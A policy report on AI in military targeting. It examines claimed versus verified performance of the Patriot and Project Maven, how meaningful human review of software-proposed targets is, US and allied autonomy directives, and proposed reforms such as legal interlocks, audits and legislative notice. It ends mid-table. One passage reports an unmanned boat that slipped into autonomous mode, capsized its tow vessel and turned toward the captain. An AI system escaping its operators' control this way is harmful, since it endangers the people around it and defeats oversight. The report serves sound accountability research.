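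## How do performance and control compare with what is claimed?

Armed forces rarely publish error rates for their weapons, so most public figures come from officials and manufacturers. When outsiders have been able to check a figure, they have sometimes found evidence for only a fraction of it. A weapon's accuracy and a person's control over it can vary independently, so claims about capability (how well a system finds, identifies or hits things) need different evidence from claims about control (whether a person could have understood an attack and stopped it).

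### The Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries tried to shoot them down. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, once put the Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* lists the official figures that followed, which fell to 96% in testimony after the war, then to 80%, 70% and 52%. By then the Army had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed the warhead in only 25% of the cases where they targeted one.

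GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, found strong evidence of success in about 9% of engagements, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. Together these make up the Army's 25%. The 9% is not an estimate of how often the Patriot worked, because the Army hadn't collected the data needed for one and Patriots may have destroyed other warheads without leaving good evidence.

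Much of the early confidence came from the Patriot's computer. A Patriot explodes near its target rather than on contact, and the computer recorded a "probable kill" if the missile detonated close to where the computer calculated the target should be. It would record one even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a Scud. The Scuds also broke up as they fell, and at least 45% of the 158 Patriots flew at debris or other false targets. Troops and television viewers saw explosions in the sky and took them for hits. The committee thought Bush and Schwarzkopf probably didn't know that their claims were false.

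Checks on the ground did little to correct the count of Scud warheads destroyed. One of the Army's main reports assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage, although some units never looked for any. The report relied on one engineer who worked in Saudi Arabia for 24 days and often reached the sites after people had filled in the craters. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also landed as duds, so a dud didn't prove that a Patriot had hit it. The team that assessed the Patriot came from the Army offices responsible for it and from Raytheon, its manufacturer.

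Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied video of about 25 Patriot interception attempts and found that nearly all had missed by hundreds of metres. Peter Zimmerman, an expert witness who defended the Patriot, said video made hits look like misses because a Scud travels 35 metres between frames, but that distance seems too small to explain Postol's results. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, made a reasonable argument in the Patriot's defence. He told the committee that a Scud warhead would flatten most houses, so the lack of such damage in cities suggested that something was stopping the warheads.

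The Army's definition of success also raised its figures. Its revised claim of 70% success in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel counted Scuds as successes if a Patriot had hit them, even if the warhead survived and exploded on the ground.

### Where Maven's 60% comes from

The most quoted figure for military AI is that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times repeated it after the Minab strike and added that Maven's rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributed the numbers to Pentagon data in a Bloomberg report, which OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) dates to late February 2024. The results came from tests, and the human analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*.

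The 60% figure is more than two and a half years old and predates the addition of Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024. It comes from a comparison of software working alone with people working alone, although officers work with the software. The press accounts don't explain whether Maven missed the other 40% of objects or labelled them wrongly, and those errors have very different consequences for civilians. The figure also has little bearing on Minab, where the wrong label came from an intelligence database.

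Another 60% figure comes from Maven's first field trial in late 2017. UAS Vision describes software that identified people, cars and types of building in video from a small drone in the Middle East. It was right about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% of the time just over a week in, after several updates.

The software did worse in Somalia, where American forces started using it at about the same time. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's history of the project, says that special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. After a contractor helped them adjust it, they sometimes found it helpful, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. This may not contradict the 80% figure from the Middle East, because software can recognise most of the objects in a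 scene and still produce many false detections.

Performance also depends heavily on the setting. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

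More data can fix some of these problems. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that engineers gathered new images from Ukraine in 2022 and retrained the software overnight. The Corps was soon passing Ukraine as many as 70 possible targets on some days, and 267 on its busiest. This was a military success, but it doesn't show how many of the 267 were correctly identified. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that large language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, but this figure also measures speed rather than accuracy.

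A system's reported confidence can also be inaccurate. A system that reports 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten. In 2021 an Air Force general said that an experimental targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. He blamed the training data. An officer relying on that rating would have had good reason to approve the target but would usually have been wrong.

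### Drones and boats

Ukrainian developers claim less for automatic targeting than some of its promoters do. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that it captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to work better against a large offensive, when vehicles are in the open. His company requires an operator's command for the final strike, to protect civilians. Matviyuk sells drones with limited autonomy, so he has a commercial reason to defend that design. But he is more believable than Kokhanovskyy, who said of his own drones that "everything will be dead", because Matviyuk is admitting a weakness in technology his company uses.

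A drone that misses half of the enemy's vehicles performs poorly, but it doesn't necessarily endanger civilians. The harm depends on what it attacks by mistake, and Matviyuk gave no figure for mistaken attacks.

American programmes have also had trouble. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not been successful on drones the US is developing for a possible war with China. Software trained on images of Chinese ships could sometimes recognise a destroyer, and developers demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson adds that ocean spray on a boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship. Fitting the software to different manufacturers' drones was also a problem.

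In a separate test, an unmanned boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, capsized the boat towing it and turned towards the captain in the water. This was a failure of control, and better recognition of Chinese destroyers would not have prevented it.

### How "95% accurate" can mislead

Suppose software classifies 10,000 vehicles on a road, 100 of them military, and is right 95% of the time for both military and civilian vehicles. It flags 95 of the military vehicles and misses five. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, which is 495. About 16% of its alerts are therefore correct (95 of 590).

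The manufacturer can truthfully call this software 95% accurate because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, though software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on this road. The manufacturer's figure is the chance that the software flags a military vehicle, but an officer may well take it as the chance that a flagged vehicle is military, which is the figure the officer needs. That chance is much lower because there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, so even a small error rate among civilian vehicles produces more alerts than all the military vehicles do.

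The same software would do much better on a test range with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, where 95% of its alerts would be correct. To do as well on the road, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 2,000.

A human check helps if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. A reviewer who is also right 95% of the time would approve about 90 of the flagged military vehicles and 25 of the civilian ones, so 78% of the approved targets would be military, a big improvement. A reviewer looking at the same blurred image as the software may make many of the same mistakes and so remove fewer civilian vehicles.

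Police in Roseville, California, had a similar problem with licence-plate cameras. Flock Safety, which makes them, says they read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. But Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026) reports that the software had misread the plate in 71% of 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and felonies. This is partly because one wrong character makes the whole reading wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of reading all seven characters correctly is 0.96⁷, or about 75%. And since few passing cars are stolen, false alerts from misread plates can outnumber genuine matches. Flock also blames older cameras that Roseville had mounted too high and too far from the traffic.

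Roseville's officers must verify an alert before acting on it, and the department says it knows of no wrongful stops or arrests. So a human check can make up for very poor alerts when the officer has time and can read the plate again.

### Who makes the final decision?

In a March 2026 video shown in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign in Iran, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Manson points out that Pentagon policy doesn't guarantee this, since it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean supervising a system rather than approving each attack.

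Even if Cooper's statement is accurate, it covers only the last step in the cycle leading to an attack. Maven's developers counted six points in that cycle at which people took part. When Manson examined the system in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike, as they did at Minab. Cooper's assurance gives civilians little protection if the person approving a target has not seen the evidence for it.

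The pace of the American campaign against Iran as a whole left time for careful review of targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Seven or eight reviewers on duty at a time could spend 30 minutes on each. At Maven's full capacity of 5,000 targets a day, the same review would require about 104 reviewers on duty around the clock, but American forces never struck at anything like that pace for long.

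Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes an interview in which Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, they had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his product and may not have meant the numbers exactly. But if they are roughly right, that person did not have time to check each target carefully, and someone else would have had to do it.

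Little is known about what information reviewers had. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That isn't necessarily careless if every image clearly shows a tank in an empty field, but it would be if the screen showed only a label and coordinates. Cooper's assurance is consistent with either case.

It is even harder to judge from outside whether reviewers have the power to refuse. Knowing how often they reject the software's proposals would help, but Cooper did not give that figure. If an investigation later found that 10% of proposals were wrong, and reviewers had rejected only 1% of all proposals, they would have let through at least nine out of every ten mistakes, however much authority they had on paper. A high rejection rate would suggest that officers felt free to refuse, although it might also mean that the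 software was poor.

### Why outsiders can't easily check

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to checking the claims. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified. Even the armed forces may not know when AI contributed to an attack. In February 2024, after a night of American strikes in Iraq and Syria, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed him. Without records of which attacks used the software, nobody can calculate how often those attacks kill civilians.

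Official counts of civilian deaths are also unreliable. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, American aircraft attacked a van carrying a labourer named Barakat Barakat and two friends. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* reports that a military review concluded the raid had harmed no civilians. Central Florida Public Media's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) found no record that the Pentagon had contacted Barakat.

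Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises a later investigation, which found that Maven had detected a van before a ground commander called in the strike on it. As far as anyone knows, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people then wrongly judged the men inside to be a threat. A performance report based on official records could therefore count this strike as a correct detection that harmed no civilians.

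The Pentagon sometimes revises its counts of civilian deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report in which the Pentagon accepted responsibility for those deaths in Yemen, the year after the strikes. The earlier official figures would have badly misled anyone who used them to judge the campaign's precision.

Manufacturers' demonstrations are easier to see but are weak evidence of performance. Before Maven began, the Pentagon paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen when a particular object appeared, which impressed the deputy defense secretary. The demonstration showed that the idea could work on suitable footage. But in Somalia, the software examined each frame separately, so its markings flickered and distracted the analysts.

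An enemy also has no reason to behave as the testers expected. Homeland Security News Wire lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways to distort what an AI system observes. A system's error rate may therefore rise during a war as the enemy learns what fools it. An enemy can also fool a system by accident, as when the badly built Scuds broke up and surrounded their warheads with debris.

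The system may also change after testing. Once engineers retrain its software, earlier test results no longer apply to the version in use. Even unchanged software can get worse as it runs. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost about 0.000000095 seconds to rounding at each count. After running continuously for 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, it was off by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travelling at 1,700 metres per second covers nearly 600 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong area. A test lasting a few hours would probably have missed the problem.

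### Could these systems save lives?

People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In December 2016, coalition forces watched a building in Raqqa, Syria, for six hours, then attacked people there after wrongly concluding that they were carrying weapons. Airwars reports that at least seven civilians died. In another case, the reason for a strike was a vehicle's speed, according to declassified documents. If the alternative is human targeting like this, software could be an improvement without being perfect.

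Software can also notice things that tired analysts miss. Manson describes five people watching drone video all day and still missing a lot. During a raid in Somalia, Maven noticed someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Such software might also find a child whom everyone has overlooked. One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten people killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google hadn't delayed the project. He had an interest in saying so, but the idea isn't absurd. The Air Force's review found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, though only to someone looking for one. Software that drew a box around children might have stopped that strike, though it would not have corrected the belief that water containers were explosives.

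Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike.

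These figures don't show that Maven caused the increase. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Some strikes may also have taken place while the troops' software was disconnected.

To show that the software reduces harm, researchers would need to compare teams that use it with teams that don't. An armed force could give both groups the footage and intelligence from past attacks whose results it has since established, including some that killed civilians. The test should count both the civilians each team approves for attack and the lawful targets it rejects, because a team could avoid every wrongful attack by approving nothing. If teams without the software are wrong in 8% of decisions and teams with it in 5%, the test would need about 1,050 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of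 detecting the difference. The cases should include a realistic proportion of civilians, unfamiliar terrain and deliberate deception, and teams should have no more time than they would get in a war.

Combat data would have to show the same result, both in deaths per strike and in total deaths. These data are harder to interpret, because commanders may use the software for the most difficult targets or only when they are in a hurry. But with more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran, the Pentagon has plenty of cases to study if its records show which attacks relied on the software and investigators can find out who died.

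## What could armed forces, legislatures and contractors change?

Armed forces can make sure someone answers for an attack by naming that person before it begins. Preventing mistakes takes more work, most of it routine, such as deciding how old a target's file may be and who must recheck it. The main American rule on autonomy helps little with this because it covers weapons but not software that only proposes targets.

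### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, since the right level depends on the circumstances. On a ship at sea, switching on a gun that shoots down missiles may be enough judgment, while a drone that hunts lorries near a town needs much narrower orders. The policy doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people think it does. The Washington think tank CSIS corrected that belief in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, and the revision didn't add such a requirement.

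The directive is more exact about how a weapon must behave. The weapon must work as expected in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they must take, which the system will take, and how to switch functions off.

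Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The weapon needs fresh approval if engineers later change its software, or commanders want to use it against new targets or in new surroundings, in ways that go beyond what the officials approved. Programme managers therefore have some room to argue that an update is too small to need new approval.

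The exemptions cover supervised defences of staffed bases and crewed ships. They also cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from drone or missile attacks, and some non-lethal systems, such as jammers. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines.

### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. In November, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026) could find no public evidence of whether it had done so. Some members of Congress may know more, because a law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain why.

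The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster. Its passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and Americans' constitutional rights. That passage doesn't mention foreign civilians, although the introduction says AI can help minimise harm to civilians.

The Pentagon has changed its practice without a new directive. On September 28, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should now finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and that one service may not repeat another's safety review unless something important has changed. The memo doesn't alter the rules for using the weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone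 guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on November 30 the Pentagon set deadlines for establishing its new Autonomous Warfare Command.

The counter-drone memo uses accountability to speed up approvals. It gives every approval step an owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. ExecutiveGov lists no matching duty for anyone who approves one. An official who has to justify only refusals will tend to approve doubtful systems. Delay can kill soldiers when drones are attacking a base, but signing a reason for each approval would take only a few minutes.

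CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider directive that treats the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system itself. The directive would then cover software like Maven, for which the rule about controls would matter a great deal. Some of the staff who prepared the strikes on Iran reportedly thought Maven checked for stale intelligence. A screen showing which checks the software did and which it left to people might have corrected them. But engineers update such software constantly, sometimes overnight, and couldn't do so if three senior officials had to approve each change. The Pentagon could apply the rules on testing and controls to targeting software without requiring the senior approvals.

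### A named officer, and limits set in advance

Australia's defence policy, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, already requires an identifiable Accountable Officer to answer for the actions, outcomes and decisions of each AI-enabled function, and nobody can transfer that accountability to a machine. Officers must document every delegation and handover. The Accountable Officer also decides how people will control the system, for example whether a person approves each action. Britain's policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select targets, a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. The American directive gives duties to many offices and to anyone who authorises or operates a weapon, but it doesn't require one named person for each function.

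Naming a responsible officer takes almost no time and ensures that an inquiry can find who was in charge. It doesn't improve the officer's decisions, and it could create a scapegoat unless the officer can refuse a deployment and has enough staff to judge it. An enemy may also threaten officers whose names become public, so an armed force could publish which post was responsible and give the name only to investigators and a legislative committee.

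Limits set in advance address a different failure, in which a weapon carries on after its commander's assumptions have stopped being true. The directive already calls for limits on time and area, and a commander could add one on the number of attacks. If scouts have seen six missile launchers, the drones might stop after six attacks. Software that mistakes civilian lorries for launchers then couldn't destroy twenty of them, but a real seventh launcher would escape.

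A useful stop condition for decision-support systems would be a limit on the age of the evidence. For example, a rule could forbid anyone to approve an attack on a fixed site unless a person has examined an image of it from the past 30 days. At ten minutes a site, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. That is little work for a campaign on that scale, provided that recent images exist. Cloud or a shortage of satellites and drones would delay some strikes.

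### Records, reviewers and civilian-harm teams

To let investigators reconstruct a decision, a log for software that proposes targets would need to record the version in use, the age of the evidence, what each reviewer opened and for how long, and who approved or rejected the target. The Pentagon already requires something similar of teams that use AI to write software. Since September 8, those teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Extending the requirement to targeting would slow decisions only slightly, since computers can record most of the information automatically. But a log can't show whether a reviewer who had an image open was paying attention to it.

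A command could test whether its reviewers catch faulty targeting records by planting some with known faults. Airport security does something similar: fictitious weapons occasionally appear on X-ray screens, and supervisors count how many the staff miss. If reviewers caught only 20 of 50 planted records, the commander would learn this before a missed fault killed anyone. The system would have to make it impossible to pass the planted records to a weapon, and they would be safest to use in an exercise run at wartime pace.

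A minimum review time would stop commanders from quietly speeding up strikes by shortening reviews. But the rule is crude, because an officer can let the time pass without examining the target, and a tank in an empty field needs less thought than a building in a town. A staffing rule seems better. If a command has enough people for 480 proper reviews a day and its commander wants 1,000 strikes, the commander would have to sign for the shorter reviews. The force could still strike at that pace, but the commander would be responsible for the decision to check less. Neither rule should apply to shooting down incoming missiles, because defenders have to fire before the missiles hit.

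Restoring the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth cut would bring back people whose job is to check who lives near a target. The revised targeting doctrine includes more on civilian harm than the previous edition, according to NDTV, but people still have to do the checking. The teams cost little, since Central Command's had only ten members before the cuts. Ten people working 12 hours each and spending half an hour on a target could review 240 targets a day, so in a fast campaign they would have to concentrate on places where civilians were likely to be. They would also need the power to correct the main database. Otherwise their warnings could end up in the wrong system, as one analyst's reportedly did in 2019.

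### Writing orders that the machine must follow

Blycha and colleagues want to build several of these safeguards into the software itself. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would work roughly as follows in an armed force:

1. The force registers each autonomous system, including the state of its software, and records the officer accountable for it.
2. A planner writes the mission order in the usual format and attaches a rule that a computer can check to each relevant paragraph. The approving officer's signature brings the order into effect.
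3. Before the system acts, a separate component called a legal interlock compares the act with those rules. It allows the act, refuses it, or refers it to a named commander.
4. If the radio link fails, a chip on board goes on applying the rules. The system's authority ends when it reaches the limits of time, area or target type.
5. Each verdict goes into a record, along with the version of the order that applied.

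The order for some kinds of attack could require separate approval from several officers' interlocks. If the software learned something new after its legal review, the system could lose its authority to act until someone had examined the change, which would help with weapons that keep learning in the field.

The paper's worked example is a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains of an imaginary country. The chip checks each manoeuvre against the plan, blocks any that falls outside it, and sends back its records when the communications link returns. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and lists testing the design in practice among its open questions.

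The design looks most promising for rules a computer can check reliably, such as an order to stay inside a certain area and stop at nine o'clock. It is much weaker where a rule depends on recognising something. If the drone's software mistakes a bus for a military lorry, and the order permits attacks on military lorries, an interlock that relies on the same label will allow the attack. The interlock would also refuse data whose origin or integrity it couldn't verify. But an outdated entry in an official database would pass that check, so somebody would still have to write a rule about the age of records.

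Lawyers and planners would need more preparation time for this, since they would have to translate each mission's orders into rules and test them. A register of every autonomous system a country owns would also attract foreign spies.

### Using AI to question AI

The essay in War on the Rocks argues that armed forces should redesign oversight because they can't keep its present form and also get the full benefit of AI's speed. It also calls on allied governments to agree now which judgments will stay human. A second AI system could act as a "live red team" that keeps challenging each proposed target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the commander is still deciding. AI could also find relevant precedents or warn that a strike would upset an ally. The essay adds that commanders have every reason to want this, because their careers and perhaps their liberty are at risk.

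Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets rest on outdated records. The second system flags eight of them, along with 5% of the 990 sound ones, or about 50. Reviewing these 58 cases for an hour each would take 58 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500. The flagged cases would get twice as much time, with far less work overall.

The other two bad targets are now in more danger, because reviewers may take the lack of a flag as approval. If the second system reads the same database as the first, it may miss all ten. The essay recognises that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and it treats automation bias and opaque software as problems for designers to solve. That is reasonable as a research programme. But it also expects governments to trust the technology more than they are comfortable with now, and they should first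 see evidence from trials that the second system catches mistakes the first one makes.

### Who investigates afterwards

Armed forces mostly investigate themselves and decide what to publish. In American aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the airlines and the aviation regulator, publishes its findings, and leaves punishment to others. A similar body for civilian deaths in war would need security clearances, access to logs and a deadline for publishing at least a redacted report. Disciplinary inquiries would have to be separate, since witnesses speak more freely to investigators who can't punish them.

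Independent inquiries can still be slow. In June 2015 Dutch jets bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosions killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands eventually appointed an independent commission, which published its findings in January 2025, long after the ministers who had been in charge left office. A rule that automatically started an inquiry after any strike with, say, ten or more reported civilian deaths would have avoided several years of argument over whether to hold one.

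Publishing reports on attacks gives up some secrecy, but the loss is manageable. The American military published a redacted account of the Kunduz hospital attack while it was still fighting in Afghanistan. Given the delays over the Minab report, a fixed publication date seems more important than full disclosure.

### Telling the legislature within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose a duty to notify legislators about autonomous cyber operations. The duty would arise when a government authorised the use of a system that can start attacks without a person approving each one, for offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt. The proposal doesn't cover drones or missiles, but a legislature could apply the same design to them.

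Within 72 hours of that authorisation, the government would have to notify a committee whose members are cleared to see secret information. In the notice, the government would confirm that an internal review had established who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The government would keep the secret evidence behind these statements, and the committee would publish a redacted summary.

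A government could easily satisfy such a rule with a few empty sentences. Malik and colleagues would therefore let the committee privately question the technical staff who did the review. They reason that a false story is easy to write but hard to keep consistent under follow-up questions. They admit that nobody has tested this in a committee that handles secrets. Politicians also tend to neglect this kind of work until someone complains. A dated notice might help by giving them something specific to respond to.

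Existing laws are a surprisingly large obstacle. Malik and colleagues looked at oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and then only for operations run under intelligence law. Australia's committee can see secrets but may not review particular operations, whether past, present or proposed. Britain's committee can consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. These limits were a condition of letting legislators see secrets at all.

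Canada's version is more workable. A minister there can block review of an ongoing operation, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would copy this and add the duty to notify the committee at the start. The committee would then have a record from the first days, even if it had to wait to examine it.

American law already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about some operations and autonomous weapons, but not about each autonomous deployment. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture operations against particular people, but only has to give a briefing on offensive cyber operations every three months. It must also report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and tell Congress when it waives the approvals required by its directive on autonomous weapons.

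A 72-hour notice can put a version of events on record before anybody knows which parts of it will be embarrassing. It can't stop a fast operation, because at the pace of the first four days in Iran, American forces would have hit about 1,500 targets before the deadline. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a government might avoid the duty to notify by never completing the internal review that triggers it, and they would close this loophole by tying the duty to the authorisation itself. The proposal also wouldn't cover software like Maven, because a person approves each attack. To cover such software, a legislature could use a different trigger, such as any plan to strike, in a single day, more than 100 targets proposed by software.

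### What suppliers should promise, and what they may refuse

To be useful, a warranty on software that flags military vehicles needs to cover the share of flagged vehicles that are actually military. Suppose a company guarantees that this share will be at least 80% on roads with ten civilian vehicles for each military one. Software that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would not meet the guarantee. Out of 100 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would flag 95 and 50, so only about 66% of its alerts would be correct. To reach 80% while still flagging 95 military vehicles, it could wrongly flag no more than about 24 civilian ones. The guarantee would not apply on roads with a higher proportion of civilian traffic, so the buyer would also know not to use the software there.

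Contracts could also require suppliers to report error rates they discover after delivery and to state plainly what their software doesn't check. After Minab, Palantir said that spotting flaws in the intelligence wasn't its job. If its contract had required it to display that limitation on screen, its position would be much stronger now. A company that hides a known defect could lose whatever immunity it has from lawsuits, which would give its managers a reason to review their own test results. Suppliers would charge more for taking on these risks, and some small firms might not bid.

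Suppliers can also try to limit how customers use their products. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and, as Just Security mentions, on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a company shouldn't decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. On February 27 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. When the war with Iran began on February 28, Claude was still running inside Maven.

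Both sides had a point. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and no commander wants a weapon that a company might switch off. But a manufacturer doesn't usurp anyone's authority by saying its crane can't safely lift more than ten tonnes, and Amodei's argument about reliability was similar. His other restriction, on surveillance, was more a matter of principle.

The limit on autonomous weapons was a narrow safeguard, though. It didn't apply to Maven, where people approved the targets, so it could not have protected the school in Minab. One company's refusal also could not have kept AI out of such weapons, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day.

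The White House's June memorandum took the Pentagon's side. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. The rule against secret changes is a good one, because an unannounced update makes earlier tests unreliable. But a supplier that finds a dangerous fault can't disable the system or materially change it without approval, so it needs a quick way to report the fault, and a named officer should have to decide within hours whether to keep using the system.

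### What to tell the public

Publishing the current targeting doctrine would be an easy start, since NDTV reports that it isn't classified. When asked about the doctrine, an official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be true now, but people who heard only that wouldn't know that the doctrine describes something different for the future.

"Human control" would mean more to the public if armed forces published how long a typical review takes, what the reviewer sees, and how often reviewers reject the software's proposals. They could also publish error rates as ranges. If auditors checked a random sample of 1,000 approved targets and found that 20 were wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%. That would mean about 100 to 300 mistakes across 10,000 targets, which a voter can weigh more easily than a claim that the software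 is "precise".

The usual objection to disclosure is that it helps the enemy, and disclosing some facts plainly does. An enemy who learns that the software can't recognise a tank under snow, or without its turret, knows how to hide one. Knowing that 1% to 3% of approved targets were wrong wouldn't help it hide anything. Review times are riskier to disclose, because an enemy that learned officers had only five minutes per target on busy days might set out hundreds of decoys to overwhelm them. An armed force could reduce this risk by publishing averages some months after a campaign and giving the details to auditors and a legislative committee immediately.

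Known failures should be treated similarly. The public needs to know that the software did badly in a new climate and that the army has restricted its use there, but not which colours or shapes caused the errors. Publishing a poor record may still encourage an enemy or give it material for propaganda. But a false record is also harmful, because the army's own commanders may believe it and rely on the system where it doesn't work.

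### The first day of the war with Iran

American forces struck about 1,000 targets on February 28, 2026, including a school that an outdated record listed as a military site. The table shows what each change would probably have done if it had been in force and followed.

| Change | Someone to answer for the strike? | Earlier warning? |
|---|---|---|
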